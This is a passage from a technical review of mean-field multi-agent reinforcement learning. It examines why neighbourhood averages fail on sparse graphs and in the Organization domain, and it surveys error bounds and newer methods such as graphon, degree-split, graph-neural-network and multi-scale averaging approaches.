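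Yet the mean-field learners did reach the optimum on the fully connected topology. He and colleagues explain that the neighbourhood includes all other agents and so "induces no approximation". This is true of the mean action but not of the pairwise factorisation, as the six pairs show. The learners could still succeed because they don't add up pair values. Yang and colleagues use the factorisation in their derivation, but it doesn't limit what a trained critic can represent. The learners used the same kind of critic on the other four topologies, so the factorisation probably didn't cause the failures there.

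A missing worker, by contrast, is a problem for any critic. Suppose that worker 1 in the diamond chooses *self* while its neighbours, workers 2 and 4, choose *balance* and *group*. Worker 1 then earns 6 if worker 3 chooses *group*, 5 if it chooses *balance* and 0 if it chooses *self*. Neither the neighbours' mean action nor a complete record of their individual actions would distinguish these cases.

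### A reward scope wider than the neighbourhood

In the Organization domain, every agent's reward scope is the whole population because, as He and colleagues state, the reward doesn't depend on the graph. The graph had no effect on the configuration learners, which received counts for everyone, so their success on five topologies is effectively a single result.

Because the population size is fixed, a mean over all the other agents would have contained the same information as those counts. With 100 agents, one agent's switch changes a proportion by only about 0.01, which could make the mean harder for a network to use when the best policy depends on a single agent. This difficulty can't have been serious, though, because the mean-field learners on the fully connected topology reached the optimum even with 100 agents.

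That dependence on a single agent is what makes a local view so costly here. Take one agent on a circle of 100 when the volume of orders is *several*, so that *group* should lead *self* by exactly one. Suppose that the other 99 are equally likely to be in either of these situations:

| *Self* | *Balance* | *Group* | Best choice for the remaining agent | Chance that both neighbours choose *group* |
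|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 49 | *group* | 24.2% |
| 48 | 1 | 50 | *self* | 25.3% |

The last column assumes that the agents are placed in random order around the circle. If the agent sees two neighbours choosing *group*, the probability that it should choose *self* rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. It could determine the right choice with certainty from the full counts or the mean over all 99.

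Agents can also coordinate without seeing one another by learning fixed roles. If 50 agents always choose *group* in this situation, 49 always choose *self*, and one always chooses *balance*, no agent needs to observe anything at run time. The learners in this experiment had to do something similar, because an IA2C actor receives only its own observations, while the critic receives the summary of the others' actions. The topology therefore mattered through its effect on training, where it determined how well the critic could guide an agent to its role.

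### A majority in every neighbourhood

The reconstructed payoffs also suggest which roles the learners ended up with. When *group* is in the majority, 100 agents earn a total bonus of 200, plus 4 for each agent that chooses *self* and 1 for each that chooses *balance*. A thirtieth of the circle's value of 9,960 is 332. Subtracting the bonus leaves 132, which is what 33 agents earn by choosing *self*. At all five population sizes on the circle, the same calculation gives a third of the agents, rounded down, choosing *self*. On the tree, nothing remains after subtracting the bonus, so every agent must have chosen *group*. On the star, 4 remains, enough for one agent to have chosen *self*.

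If this is right, the learners on these topologies lost reward by choosing *group* much more often than the organisation needed, not by being selfish. A third is also the largest share that can choose *self* on a circle while *group* outnumbers it in every neighbourhood, because each neighbourhood consists of an agent and its two neighbours, and only one of the three can choose *self*. In a group of two, neither can, because one *self* and one *group* would tie.

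| An agent and its neighbours | Most that can choose *self* | Predicted value per agent | Value per agent in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at the ends of a star or tree | 0 | 60 | 60 to 64 |
| 3, on the circle | 1 | 100 | 99 to 100 |
| 5, inside the lattice | 2 | 108 | 95 to 104 |
| 100, fully connected | 49 | 119 | 119 |

The prediction for the lattice is too high, perhaps because agents at its edges and corners have smaller neighbourhoods. The other predictions match the results closely. They also make He and colleagues' point about small neighbourhoods more specific: a majority of one in each neighbourhood adds up to a far larger majority in the organisation. They also explain why larger populations didn't help. The share of agents that can choose *self* depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which stays at three on a circle of any length.

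This account is an inference from total rewards, since the paper doesn't report how many agents chose each action. It also doesn't explain why the values on the tree imply that no agent chose *balance*. In a group of two, one *balance* and one *group* would keep *group* ahead and earn more than two *group* actions.

A local critic doesn't obviously lead to local majorities either. If it trains on the true rewards, it should learn an agent's average reward over whatever the unseen agents do. When the actor doesn't use the summary as an input, a local critic and a critic with full counts give it the same update on average, provided both are accurate for the current policies. The local critic's estimates already average over the unseen agents, while the full-count critic's updates average over them across training steps. Missing agents would still make training harder, because the local critic's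 estimates become outdated whenever the unseen agents change their policies. But this seems more likely to make learning unreliable than to produce a majority in each neighbourhood.

A locally calculated group reward would be a more natural cause. In a footnote on the diamond, He and colleagues calculate each worker's group reward from its own action and the mean action of its neighbours. If the training code did the same, the mean-field learners were maximising a different reward from the one in the results table, and a majority in each neighbourhood could have been a good solution for that reward. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code for this first. The failures would still come from missing agents rather than from averaging, but those agents would be missing from the reward as well as from the critic's input.

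### A sparse graph with a local reward

MF-Q succeeded on Yang and colleagues' Ising model, a sparse lattice with overlapping neighbourhoods, so this kind of topology isn't a problem in itself. The lattice has no missing agents, because each spin's reward depends on exactly the spins in its neighbourhood.

The Ising model is also easier because a switch that raises one spin's reward also raises the total. When a spin switches to agree with more of its neighbours, their combined reward rises by as much as its own. In the Organization domain, an agent that switches from *group* to *self* gains 4 in individual reward but may make everyone lose the bonus. The two experiments also used different algorithms, and only the Organization domain has a hidden state. The comparison therefore supports the explanation based on reward scope but doesn't prove it.

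Each interior spin in the Ising lattice belongs to four neighbourhoods, which also contradicts He and colleagues' remark that earlier tests had only one neighbourhood or several nearly isolated ones. A better criticism would be that none of the 2018 tests clearly had a reward that depended on agents outside the neighbourhood. Gaussian Squeeze has a global reward and, it seems, a global average, while the Ising model has a local reward and a local average. The learners failed in the Organization experiment, which combined a global reward with a local average.

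### The experiment that would separate the causes

To test whether the failures come from missing agents or from the average itself, one would vary the agents covered and the type of summary independently. This gives four kinds of learner, and He and colleagues have already trained three of them.

| | Mean action | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours only** | 50 to 89% of the optimum on the lattice, circle, star and tree | Not run |
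| **Whole population** | Optimum, on the fully connected topology | Optimum |

Averaging over the whole population doesn't have to be tested again on the other topologies. The graph doesn't affect the rewards, so a learner that averaged over all 99 other agents on a circle would face exactly the same problem as one on the fully connected topology.

The bottom row compares a mean with counts for the same agents and shows no difference at any of the five population sizes. The left-hand column compares neighbours with the whole population, using the same type of summary, and shows a large gap. In this domain, leaving agents out is therefore enough to cause the failures, and averaging does no visible harm when every agent is included.

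No experiment has tested whether averaging does additional harm when agents are missing, but it probably doesn't. Each agent in these methods has its own critic and a fixed number of neighbours, so local counts contain the same information as a local mean. On a circle, where each agent has two neighbours, the counts are twice the mean. If a learner with local counts still did better, it would probably be because its network trains more easily on whole numbers than on proportions. Averaging could do additional harm if agents with different numbers of neighbours shared a critic.

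Later work on the domain hasn't filled the gap. *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems* (2023) replaces the configuration with a population summary learned by a neural network. It tests the method on a fully connected Organization domain, where all agents share one neighbourhood, and on a version where employees can join and leave. These tests help compare summaries, but they can't show what happens when a summary leaves agents out.

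A proper version of the experiment would train all four learners with the same base algorithm, the same size of critic and the same organisation-wide reward, and would repeat each run several times. It should report how many agents chose each action as well as the total reward, since the local majorities would then be directly visible. Two extra conditions would make the result more convincing:

- **Random neighbours.** Each agent on the circle averages two fixed agents picked at random instead of the two next to it. The reward ignores the graph, so if the number of missing agents is what matters, the learners should do about as badly as before. But if they were forming majorities among adjacent agents, the pattern of one *self* in every three should disappear.
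- **A local bonus.** The group reward and the changes in financial health depend only on an agent and its neighbours, with a separate health level for each neighbourhood. This narrows the reward scope without changing the topology or the mean action. Agents further away can still matter by influencing a neighbour's later choices, so a single-step version would be the cleanest test. If the local mean then did as well as the full configuration, the mismatch between reward scope and neighbourhood would be the cause of the original failures. If it still did worse, something else about training on a sparse topology would have to be responsible.

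## Estimating the error from the number of neighbours

In the Organization domain, agents averaged over a few neighbours although their rewards depended on everyone. Methods based on mean-field games and mean-field control can make the opposite mistake on a sparse graph, where an agent's reward and next state depend on a few neighbours but the method uses the population mean field to describe those neighbours. The resulting error doesn't go away as the population grows, because it depends mainly on how many neighbours an agent has and how strongly their choices are correlated.

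### How far a neighbourhood strays from the population

Suppose that half of a large population cooperates, and that an agent's $d$ neighbours behave like an independent random sample. On average, half of them cooperate too, but the share varies from one neighbourhood to the next with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{d}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The spread is 0.35 for two neighbours, 0.25 for four and 0.05 for 100. To halve the spread, an agent needs four times as many neighbours. Population size doesn't appear in the formula, so neighbourhoods on a circle vary just as much with a million agents as with a hundred.

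The effect on the average reward depends on the shape of the reward function. If the reward is proportional to the share $x$ of cooperating neighbours, the average is still correct, as it was with an expected mean action. The table shows the error for two other rewards, $x^2$ and $|x - 0.5|$, when a method uses 0.5 instead of the actual shares.

| Neighbours | Standard deviation of the share | Chance that all neighbours act alike | Error for $x^2$ | Error for $\lvert x-0.5\rvert$ |
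|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 100 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |

The error for $x^2$ is exactly the variance of the share, $0.25/d$. For other smooth rewards, the first-order effects of the deviations also cancel, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/d$. The reward $|x-0.5|$ has a kink at the population's share, where these effects do not cancel, so its error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The same arithmetic applies when a method averages a random sample of an agent's neighbours.

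Errors for individual agents are larger than these averages. With the reward $x^2$, an agent on a circle earns 0 if both its neighbours defect and 1 if both cooperate. The population mean field gives 0.25 in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the mean field can't treat the two agents differently.

One theorem seems to be an exception to this limit. In *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022) consider agents that give one another unequal weights, a setting that includes the circle. They state that the error of mean-field control is at most of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the reward is linear in the weighted averages (plus a term for the agent's own state and action) and the weights are *doubly stochastic*, meaning that the weights each agent gives sum to one, and so do the weights it receives.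 On a circle, each agent counts half towards each of two neighbourhoods, so the mean of the neighbourhood averages equals the population share. This fails on a star of 100 agents, because the centre counts fully towards 99 neighbourhoods.

This argument works for the rewards, but it fails for non-linear transitions, which the theorem also allows. Suppose that agents on a circle cooperate with probability 0.5, that an agent's next state is good with probability $x^2$, and that a good state earns 1. For any number of agents, the average reward after one step is 0.375, but mean-field control predicts 0.25. This example meets all the theorem's conditions if the discount factor is small enough. In Mondal and colleagues' experiments with firms that each have five neighbours, the error fell as the number of firms grew, even with slightly non-linear rewards, whose exponents were 1.1 and 1.2. But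 those rewards are so close to linear that an error of this kind would be hard to see.

### Neighbours that influence one another

Real neighbours are seldom an independent sample. If the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of their share becomes

$$\frac{0.25}{d}\big[1+(d-1)\rho\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the standard deviation is 0.39 for two neighbours, 0.32 for four and 0.23 for 100. The average over 100 such neighbours varies about as much as the average over five independent ones, and adding more neighbours hardly reduces the variation.

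Neighbours become correlated because they respond to one another and to agents they have in common. Lacker, Ramanan and Wu (2019) explain in *Local weak convergence and propagation of ergodicity for sparse networks* that on a complete graph of $n$ agents, one agent's influence on another is of order $1/n$, so the agents in any small group become nearly independent of one another as the population grows. On a sparse graph, neighbours interact strongly and stay dependent at any population size.

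Correlation can cause errors even when the effects of the neighbours are additive. Suppose an infected agent infects each healthy neighbour at a fixed rate. The number of new infections then depends on how often healthy and infected agents are next to each other. A healthy agent tends to have fewer infected neighbours than average, since infected neighbours would probably have infected it already. A method that treats neighbours as independent therefore predicts too many infections.

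Keliger and Ráth (2024), in *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks*, give bounds for this kind of error. They study processes without learning, in which agents change state one at a time. Their approximation treats neighbours as independent but keeps separate probabilities for each agent, which makes it more detailed than a single mean field for the whole population. If no agent's degree exceeds a fixed multiple of the average degree $d$, the error in any agent's probabilities is at most of order $1/d$. Earlier bounds were of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. They also show that for some processes the error is at least $1/(32d)$, so the error doesn't vanish if the population grows while the degree stays fixed.

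The order of the error shows how it scales, but not whether it is small. If every agent in a graph has $d$ neighbours that together influence it at a rate of one per unit of time, the upper bound on the error at time $t$ is $2te^{2t}/d$. At $t=1$ this is 0.15 for 100 neighbours. For four neighbours it is 3.7, which is useless because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. By $t=2$ the bound is above 1 for 100 neighbours too.

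The population average fluctuates much less than the neighbourhood averages. On the same graph, if the agents start in independent states, the variance of a population share is at most $e^{2t}/N$ for any degree. On a circle of 10,000 agents, the share's standard deviation at $t=1$ is therefore below 0.03. So a smooth population curve in the training logs is not evidence that the mean field describes each agent's surroundings.

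On a star, even the population average can be unpredictable. In an example by Keliger and Ráth, the centre starts infected with probability one half and can infect the outer agents, which can't infect anyone. With an infection rate of one, about 63 per cent of the outer agents are infected at $t=1$ if the centre started infected, and none otherwise. Averaged over the two cases, the share is 32 per cent. The agent-by-agent approximation predicts 39 per cent, but the share in a large population is never near either figure. Adding outer agents doesn't make the share more predictable, because they all depend on the same centre.

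With a simulator, one can measure the error without assuming anything about correlations. At every step, one records each agent's neighbourhood share and the population share, evaluates the reward function and transition probabilities with each share, and compares the results. The measurement holds only for the policy that generated the data, so it has to be repeated as the policy changes.

### What mean-field theory gets wrong about magnets

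The Ising model shows how badly a population average can mislead when neighbours imitate one another. With no external field, the mean-field equation given earlier becomes, for a spin with $z$ neighbours,

$$m = \tanh(zKm),$$

where $m$ is the average spin and $K$ is the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature. If $zK$ is at most 1, the only solution is $m=0$, a disordered magnet. If $zK$ is larger, there are also solutions in which most spins line up. In units where the coupling strength is 1, the predicted critical temperature is therefore simply the number of neighbours. (The MF-Q experiment described earlier scales its rewards differently, so its transition is near 1.2.)

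| Graph | Neighbours | Mean-field critical temperature | Actual critical temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | None: disordered at every temperature above zero |
| Square lattice | 4 | 4 | 2.269 |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | 6 | 4.51 |

The prediction improves with the number of neighbours, but for the chain it gets the kind of behaviour wrong as well as the temperature. At a temperature of 1, mean-field theory predicts that 98 per cent of the spins in a chain point the same way, when in fact half point each way. Adjacent spins agree 88 per cent of the time, so nearly every neighbourhood looks ordered. But about one link in eight joins spins that disagree, and these links divide the chain into stretches of roughly eight spins, alternately all up and all down.

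Agents on a circle that prefer to match their neighbours can behave in the same way. A population model may predict that they all settle on one convention when they actually form short stretches with different conventions. MF-Q would avoid this error, as it did on the Ising lattice.

### Guarantees when everyone interacts with everyone

Whether a mean-field guarantee applies depends on how the number of neighbours changes as the population grows.

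| Type of graph | Neighbours per agent | What describes a very large population | Does the population mean field work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | Everyone else | One distribution | Yes, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ under further conditions |
| Dense | A fixed share of the population | One distribution for each position in the graph | Yes, if each position has its own mean field |
| Slowly growing degree | More and more, but a shrinking share | The all-to-all limit, on simple random graphs | Yes, but large populations may be necessary |
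| Sparse | A bounded number on average | A distribution over neighbourhoods | Not in general |

For the all-to-all case, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, ask how good the equilibrium policy of an infinite population is for $N$ agents. They measure *exploitability*, the most that one agent could gain by switching to another policy while the others keep to this one. Over $H$ steps, they show that it is at most of order

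$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}.$$

Here $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two population distributions. If $L$ is below 1, differences shrink with each step and the second fraction stays bounded. But with $L = 2$ and 20 steps, that fraction is about a million, and cancelling it with $\sqrt{N}$ would take about a trillion agents.

This is only an upper bound, but Yardim and colleagues also construct a game with six states and two actions in which errors do grow exponentially. Agents are on the left or the right, and in each two-step round, each agent moves to the left with a probability that rises steeply with the share of agents already there. An infinite population that starts evenly split stays evenly split, but a finite one starts slightly off balance, and each round magnifies the imbalance.

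Suppose that each round multiplies the imbalance by five, and that once one side's share passes 60 per cent, everyone moves to that side in the next round. A population of 10,000 typically starts about half a percentage point from an even split. If 50.5 per cent start on the left, the share rises to 52.5, then 62.5 and then 100 per cent, ignoring the new randomness in each round. With a million agents, it typically takes five rounds instead of three for everyone to end up on one side. The exploitability of the mean-field policy in this game grows in proportion to the horizon $H$ unless the number of agents is at least of order $2^H$.

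For infinite-horizon games with a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.71, a similar construction shows that exploitability can fall as slowly as $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At that rate, halving exploitability would take about 96 times as many agents when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $6\times10^{20}$ times as many when $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

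These are worst cases. The exponential growth disappears if the population affects rewards but not transitions, because $L$ is then 1 and the bound is of order $H^3/\sqrt{N}$. For discounted games, the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate holds whenever the population's dynamics don't magnify differences, so it is worth checking for tipping points, where a small majority attracts everyone else, before relying on a large $N$.

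Mean-field games can also be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game with many players. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time for all such games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, which computer scientists doubt. The result holds even with two time steps and transitions that don't depend on the population. In the stationary version, finding a stable population distribution for a fixed policy is also PPAD-complete. Finding the equilibrium is tractable with known algorithms if the game is monotone and the population doesn't affect transitions.

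### Dense graphs and slowly growing neighbourhoods

Agents on a dense graph have many neighbours, but they don't all have the same ones. Suppose a company has two departments of 500 people, and any two people work together with probability 0.8 if they share a department and 0.2 if they don't. Each person works with about 400 people from their own department and 100 from the other. If everyone in the first department cooperates and nobody in the second does, the share of cooperators is 0.5 across the company, but about 0.8 or 0.2 among a person's neighbours, depending on that person's department. A separate mean field for each department solves the problem, and the sampling spread is small because each person has about 500 neighbours.

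A *graphon* generalises this example. Each agent has a position between 0 and 1, and a function $W(u,v)$ gives the probability or strength of a link between positions $u$ and $v$. In the company, $W$ has just two values, 0.8 and 0.2. A graphon can describe the overall pattern of links in a dense graph as it grows. Each position then has a mean field that weights other positions by $W$. Mondal and colleagues point out that a practical method has to divide the positions into a finite number of groups, since in general there are infinitely many. For dense weighted graphs, Keliger and Ráth cite an error bound of order $1/N$ by Gast and colleagues. This agrees with Keliger and Ráth's own $1/d$ bound, since the degree in these graphs grows in proportion to the population.

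Graphons don't help on sparse graphs. An agent on a circle is linked to two of the $N-1$ others, a share that falls to zero as $N$ grows. The limiting graphon is zero everywhere, so it describes a population in which no agents interact.

Some graphs fall between dense and sparse because their average degree grows without limit but more slowly than the population. The simplest example is an *Erdős-Rényi graph*, which links every pair of agents independently with the same probability. *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs* (2020) states that interacting processes on these graphs approach the same limit as on the complete graph if the expected degree grows without bound, and calls this clearly the minimal threshold for mean-field behaviour.

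Convergence can be very slow. If the average degree is the natural logarithm of $N$, an agent has about 7 neighbours in a population of a thousand and 14 in a population of a million. If we ignore correlations, the spread of the neighbourhood share falls only from 0.19 to 0.13. These theorems also concern sequences of growing graphs, whereas a designer usually has one graph of a fixed size that doesn't belong to any particular sequence. The graph's actual degrees are a better guide to the likely error than the name of its class.

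### Describing neighbourhoods instead of the population

For sparse graphs, mathematicians use a different kind of limit. They look at the part of the graph within $k$ links of a randomly chosen agent. If the probability of each possible neighbourhood converges as the graph grows, for every fixed $k$, the graphs have a *local weak limit*. The limit of a growing circle is an infinite line, and the limit of an Erdős-Rényi graph with a fixed average degree is a random tree. The limit of a square lattice is an infinite lattice with no boundary, because the share of agents on the boundary falls from 36 per cent with 100 agents to 0.4 per cent with a million.

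Some graphs with a small average degree have no such limit. On a star, almost every agent has one neighbour, but a map of radius two contains the whole population, so it grows as agents are added. The theorems below therefore don't cover the star.

Lacker and colleagues prove that if the graphs and the agents' initial states converge locally, so does the process that runs on them. Under a slightly stronger form of convergence, the population distribution also approaches a fixed limit. Calculating that limit requires following an agent and its surroundings on the limiting graph, because the current population distribution doesn't determine the next one. The theorems take the agents' behaviour as given, so a control method still has to find a good policy without tracking every possible neighbourhood.

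### Splitting agents by their number of neighbours

Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025), in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, make the problem manageable by keeping a separate mean field for each degree. All agents with the same number of neighbours share a policy, and the aim is to maximise a common reward. For any fixed set of policies, they prove that the mean field of each degree approaches its limit as the population grows. If the reward depends continuously on these mean fields, the total reward converges too. (The bonus in the Organization domain depends on a majority of one agent, so it isn't continuous in this sense.)

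Their main targets are *power-law* networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few have very many. The exact limit is too complicated to compute on such networks, because the number of possible neighbourhoods grows at least exponentially with the degree. Ignoring the well-connected agents wouldn't work either, because many links lead to them. In a power law with exponent 2.5, only about 4 per cent of agents have more than five neighbours, but a random link from one agent to another leads to one of them about a third of the time.

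Fabian and colleagues therefore use a *two systems approximation*:

1. They choose a threshold $k^*$. Each degree up to $k^*$ has its own mean field, and all agents with more neighbours share one.
2. They combine these into the distribution of states at the other end of a random link. A group's weight is its share of link ends, so well-connected agents count for more than their numbers suggest.
3. Agents above the threshold see exactly this distribution, as if they had infinitely many neighbours.
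4. For an agent with $k \le k^*$ neighbours, they draw $k$ states at random from the distribution and average the agent's transitions over the possible draws.

Suppose the distribution in step 2 is half infected. An agent above the threshold sees half its neighbours infected. An agent with two neighbours sees none, one or two infected, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The method thus restores the sampling spread for the agents where it is largest. But it draws the neighbours independently at every step, so it leaves out the correlations between them. A version that needs more computation, the *extensive approximation*, tracks an agent's state and neighbourhood together and captures some of this dependence.

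Fabian and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing its predictions with simulations on eight real networks, from a network of cities with about 14,000 nodes to YouTube with 3.2 million. They used four problems. In SIS, agents can catch an infection repeatedly, and in SIR they become immune after recovering. In the colouring problem, agents change colour to match a target distribution, and in the rumour problem, they decide whether to spread a rumour. The rival methods, based on Lp graphons and graphexes, extend graphons to moderately sparse graphs but still assume that the average degree grows without limit.

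The table gives the average difference between the predicted and simulated distributions on the YouTube network, where 0 per cent is a perfect match and 100 per cent the worst possible.

| Problem | Lp graphon | Graphex | Two systems | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 22.9% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| SIR | 8.9% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Colouring | 38.5% | 8.8% | 0.2% | Too slow to run |
| Rumour | 19.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% | Too slow to run |

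The two systems approximation had a lower error than both competing methods on every network and problem, though sometimes only slightly. For SIR on the Enron email network, its error was 0.91 per cent and the graphex method's was 0.99 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for each. The extensive version was usually a little more accurate, so ignoring the correlations it captures caused a modest error in the two infection problems. These figures measure how well a method predicts the population, and an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good policy.

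For training, Fabian and colleagues treat the whole population as a single learner. At each step, a high-level policy takes the mean fields as input and selects a rule for the agents in each degree group to follow. They trained one version in the approximate model and another on the actual network. They compared both with independent learners on artificial power-law networks of 167 to 1,598 agents, allowing 24 hours of training on 96 processors.

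The version that trained on the actual network beat the independent learners in all 16 comparisons. With 1,598 agents, it scored −11.1 against their −22.4 on SIS, −6.3 against −7.7 on SIR, −6.9 against −8.2 on colouring and 0.17 against 0.12 on the rumour problem. The version that trained in the model scored 1.33 on the rumour problem, but in the model rather than on the network. The scores are the best each method reached, without a measure of spread, and nobody knows the optimum for these problems. The comparison also doesn't include MF-Q or any other learner that averages its own neighbours' actions.

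In these experiments, an agent's rule depended only on its own state and degree group, although the theory also allows rules that depend on the neighbours' states. Two healthy agents that each had three neighbours therefore behaved alike, even if one had three infected neighbours and the other had none.

### Using the whole neighbourhood

Schmidt and Cui keep the information that the degree groups leave out. In their method, the state of the system is the distribution of neighbourhood maps, with every agent's state marked on its map. Unlike a distribution of states alone, this can record, for example, that 5 per cent of agents are healthy, have four neighbours and are next to exactly two infected agents.

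A *graph neural network* makes such a large distribution usable. Each layer updates every agent's summary using its previous summary and those of its neighbours, so after $k$ layers the summary reflects the neighbourhood within $k$ links. The method then averages the summaries over all agents. This average depends only on how common each kind of neighbourhood is, which is the information in the distribution. A high-level policy uses the average to choose a local rule, and each agent applies that rule to its own surroundings. Standard networks of this kind produce identical summaries for some neighbourhoods with different links, so the method can't always distinguish them.

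When many time steps remain, an optimal policy may depend on distant agents, but a neural network with few layers can still be nearly optimal. Schmidt and Cui prove that the loss from looking only $k$ links away shrinks exponentially with $k$ if no agent has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, a change in one agent's state alters a neighbour's transition probabilities by at most $\alpha$, and $\alpha\Delta^2$ is below 1. On a circle, $\alpha$ must therefore be below 0.25. The limit is 0.0625 on a square lattice and about 0.0001 on a star of 100 agents. The result does not cover power-law networks with no maximum degree.

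The first experiment in the same paper falls outside these conditions. It simulates an epidemic on a 20 × 20 grid, where one infected neighbour raises a healthy agent's chance of infection from 0 to 0.25, so $\alpha\Delta^2$ is at least 4. Agents can isolate themselves or get vaccinated, and infection carries a larger penalty than vaccination. A learner given only population statistics and degrees, modelled on the method of Fabian and colleagues, learned to vaccinate everyone. When agents could also observe whether a neighbour was infected, they vaccinated more selectively and had substantially lower losses. Giving the high-level policy information about neighbourhoods as well did not improve the results, so in this experiment it was enough for each agent to observe whether a direct neighbour was infected.

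In the second experiment, the high-level policy needs information about neighbourhoods too. The graph consists of 20 separate triangles, and five of the 60 agents start infected. These five are spread across either five triangles or four. The infection always spreads within a triangle, vaccination is expensive, and there is a large penalty if too many triangles have at least two infected agents. The best response is to vaccinate when the infected agents are in five triangles and do nothing when they are in four.

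The population mean field is the same in both cases, with one agent in twelve infected. Splitting agents by degree doesn't help because every agent has two neighbours. The graph neural network learned to respond differently to the two cases, while the learner without neighbourhood information used one compromise policy for both. The printed set-up mistakenly applies the penalty only if more than 25 per cent of triangles are affected, but the five triangles in the scattered case are exactly 25 per cent. A reproduction needs to apply the penalty at 25 per cent or more. Otherwise, neither case can trigger it and vaccination is never worthwhile.

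## Changing which agents are averaged and how they are weighted

Most attempts to repair MF-Q keep an average of other agents' actions and change what goes into it. One formula covers many of them:

$$\tilde a^j = \sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}(j)} w^j_k\,a^k, \qquad \sum_k w^j_k = 1.$$

In ordinary MF-Q, the set $\mathcal{S}(j)$ is agent $j$'s neighbourhood and every weight is $1/N^j$. A designer can enlarge the set, change the weights or keep several separate averages. If an agent is not in $\mathcal{S}(j)$, the sum omits its action whatever the weights are. Changing the weights alone therefore couldn't have given the learners in the Organization domain the information they lacked on the circle, lattice, star and tree topologies.

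### Enlarging the neighbourhood

The most direct fix is to average over the agent's whole reward scope. In the Organization domain, that scope includes every agent, so the critic gets the same input as on the fully connected topology, where the learners reached the optimum. Averaging over more agents doesn't lengthen the input, but it requires collecting more actions, which is harder with physical robots than in a simulator.

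Partly enlarging the neighbourhoods might recover most of the loss. The rewards on the circle suggested that *group* had a majority in every neighbourhood of three, so only a third of the agents could choose *self*. Requiring a *group* majority in wider neighbourhoods would let more agents choose *self*.

| Agents averaged on each side | Neighbourhood, including the agent | Most that can choose *self* | Predicted value per agent | Share of the optimum |
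|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 84% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 108 | 91% |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 114.5 | 96% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 117.1 | 98% |
| Everyone | 100 | 49 | 119.1 | 100% |

Only the first and last rows correspond to experiments. The others extend an explanation that was itself inferred from total rewards, so they could easily be wrong. Testing them would take little work, since only the averaging code has to change.

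Delayed effects can make the necessary neighbourhood much larger. Under Schmidt and Cui's planning-horizon result, it includes 220 other agents on a large square lattice with ten steps left, compared with 20 on a circle. *Revisiting Neighbourhoods in Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the choice of neighbourhood as a separate research question.

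If averaging over everyone takes too much computation, an agent can average over a sample of the whole population. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with graphons to handle interactions of different strengths with less computation than earlier graphon methods. By the same arithmetic used earlier for neighbourhoods, if half of 99 agents cooperate, the share in a plain random sample of 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.10. That may be good enough for a reward that changes smoothly with the share, but it is too imprecise to determine whether *group* leads *self* by one agent in a hundred.

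### A near average and a far average

Some tasks depend both on the agents nearby and on the whole population. *Multi-scale mean field learning for adaptive decision making in multi-agent systems* (2025) keeps an average for each. The far average covers all $N$ agents, and the near average covers the $k$ agents closest on the map:

$$m_{\text{far}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i, \qquad m^j_{\text{near}} = \sum_{i\in \mathcal{N}_k(j)} w_{ji}\,\pi_i, \qquad m^j = m_{\text{far}} + m^j_{\text{near}}.$$

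Here $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s vector of action probabilities. The weights $w_{ji}$ come from an *attention mechanism*, a part of the network that learns to score each neighbour's relevance. The method, MSMF-Q, is otherwise similar to MF-Q.

The formulas average action probabilities, which gives an expected mean, but the network description averages the actions themselves, so an implementer has to choose between them. If the reward depends on a narrow majority, the average has to use the actual actions.

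The formulas also add the two averages, while the network is described as concatenating them. Adding them can lose information. With two actions, if the neighbours all agree and the population is evenly split, the near average is (1, 0) and the far average is (0.5, 0.5), which add up to (1.5, 0.5). The sum is the same if the neighbours are evenly split and the population all agrees. A network that encodes each average separately before adding may still distinguish the two cases, but concatenation is safer.

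The paper's theoretical argument for the sum doesn't work. The paper claims that if each average alone gives nearly the right Q-value, the error for their sum is at most the two errors added together. But a Q-function that is linear in its input and correctly returns 3 for either average returns 6 for their sum, which is an error of 3 when the claimed bound is 0. In practice, the network trains on the combined input and can learn the right scale, so this flaw is little evidence of how well the method performs.

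The main experiment is a battle between two armies of 128 agents, with the same rewards as the 2018 battle game and $k = 16$. In 50 games per pairing, MSMF-Q won 88 per cent against MF-Q and 58 per cent against AMF-Q, an earlier method that applies attention to nearby agents but has no far average. AMF-Q beat MF-Q in 82 per cent of games, so most of the improvement over MF-Q came without a separate far average. MSMF-Q's lead over AMF-Q is uncertain, because if the two were equally good, MSMF-Q would still win at least 29 of 50 games about one time in six.

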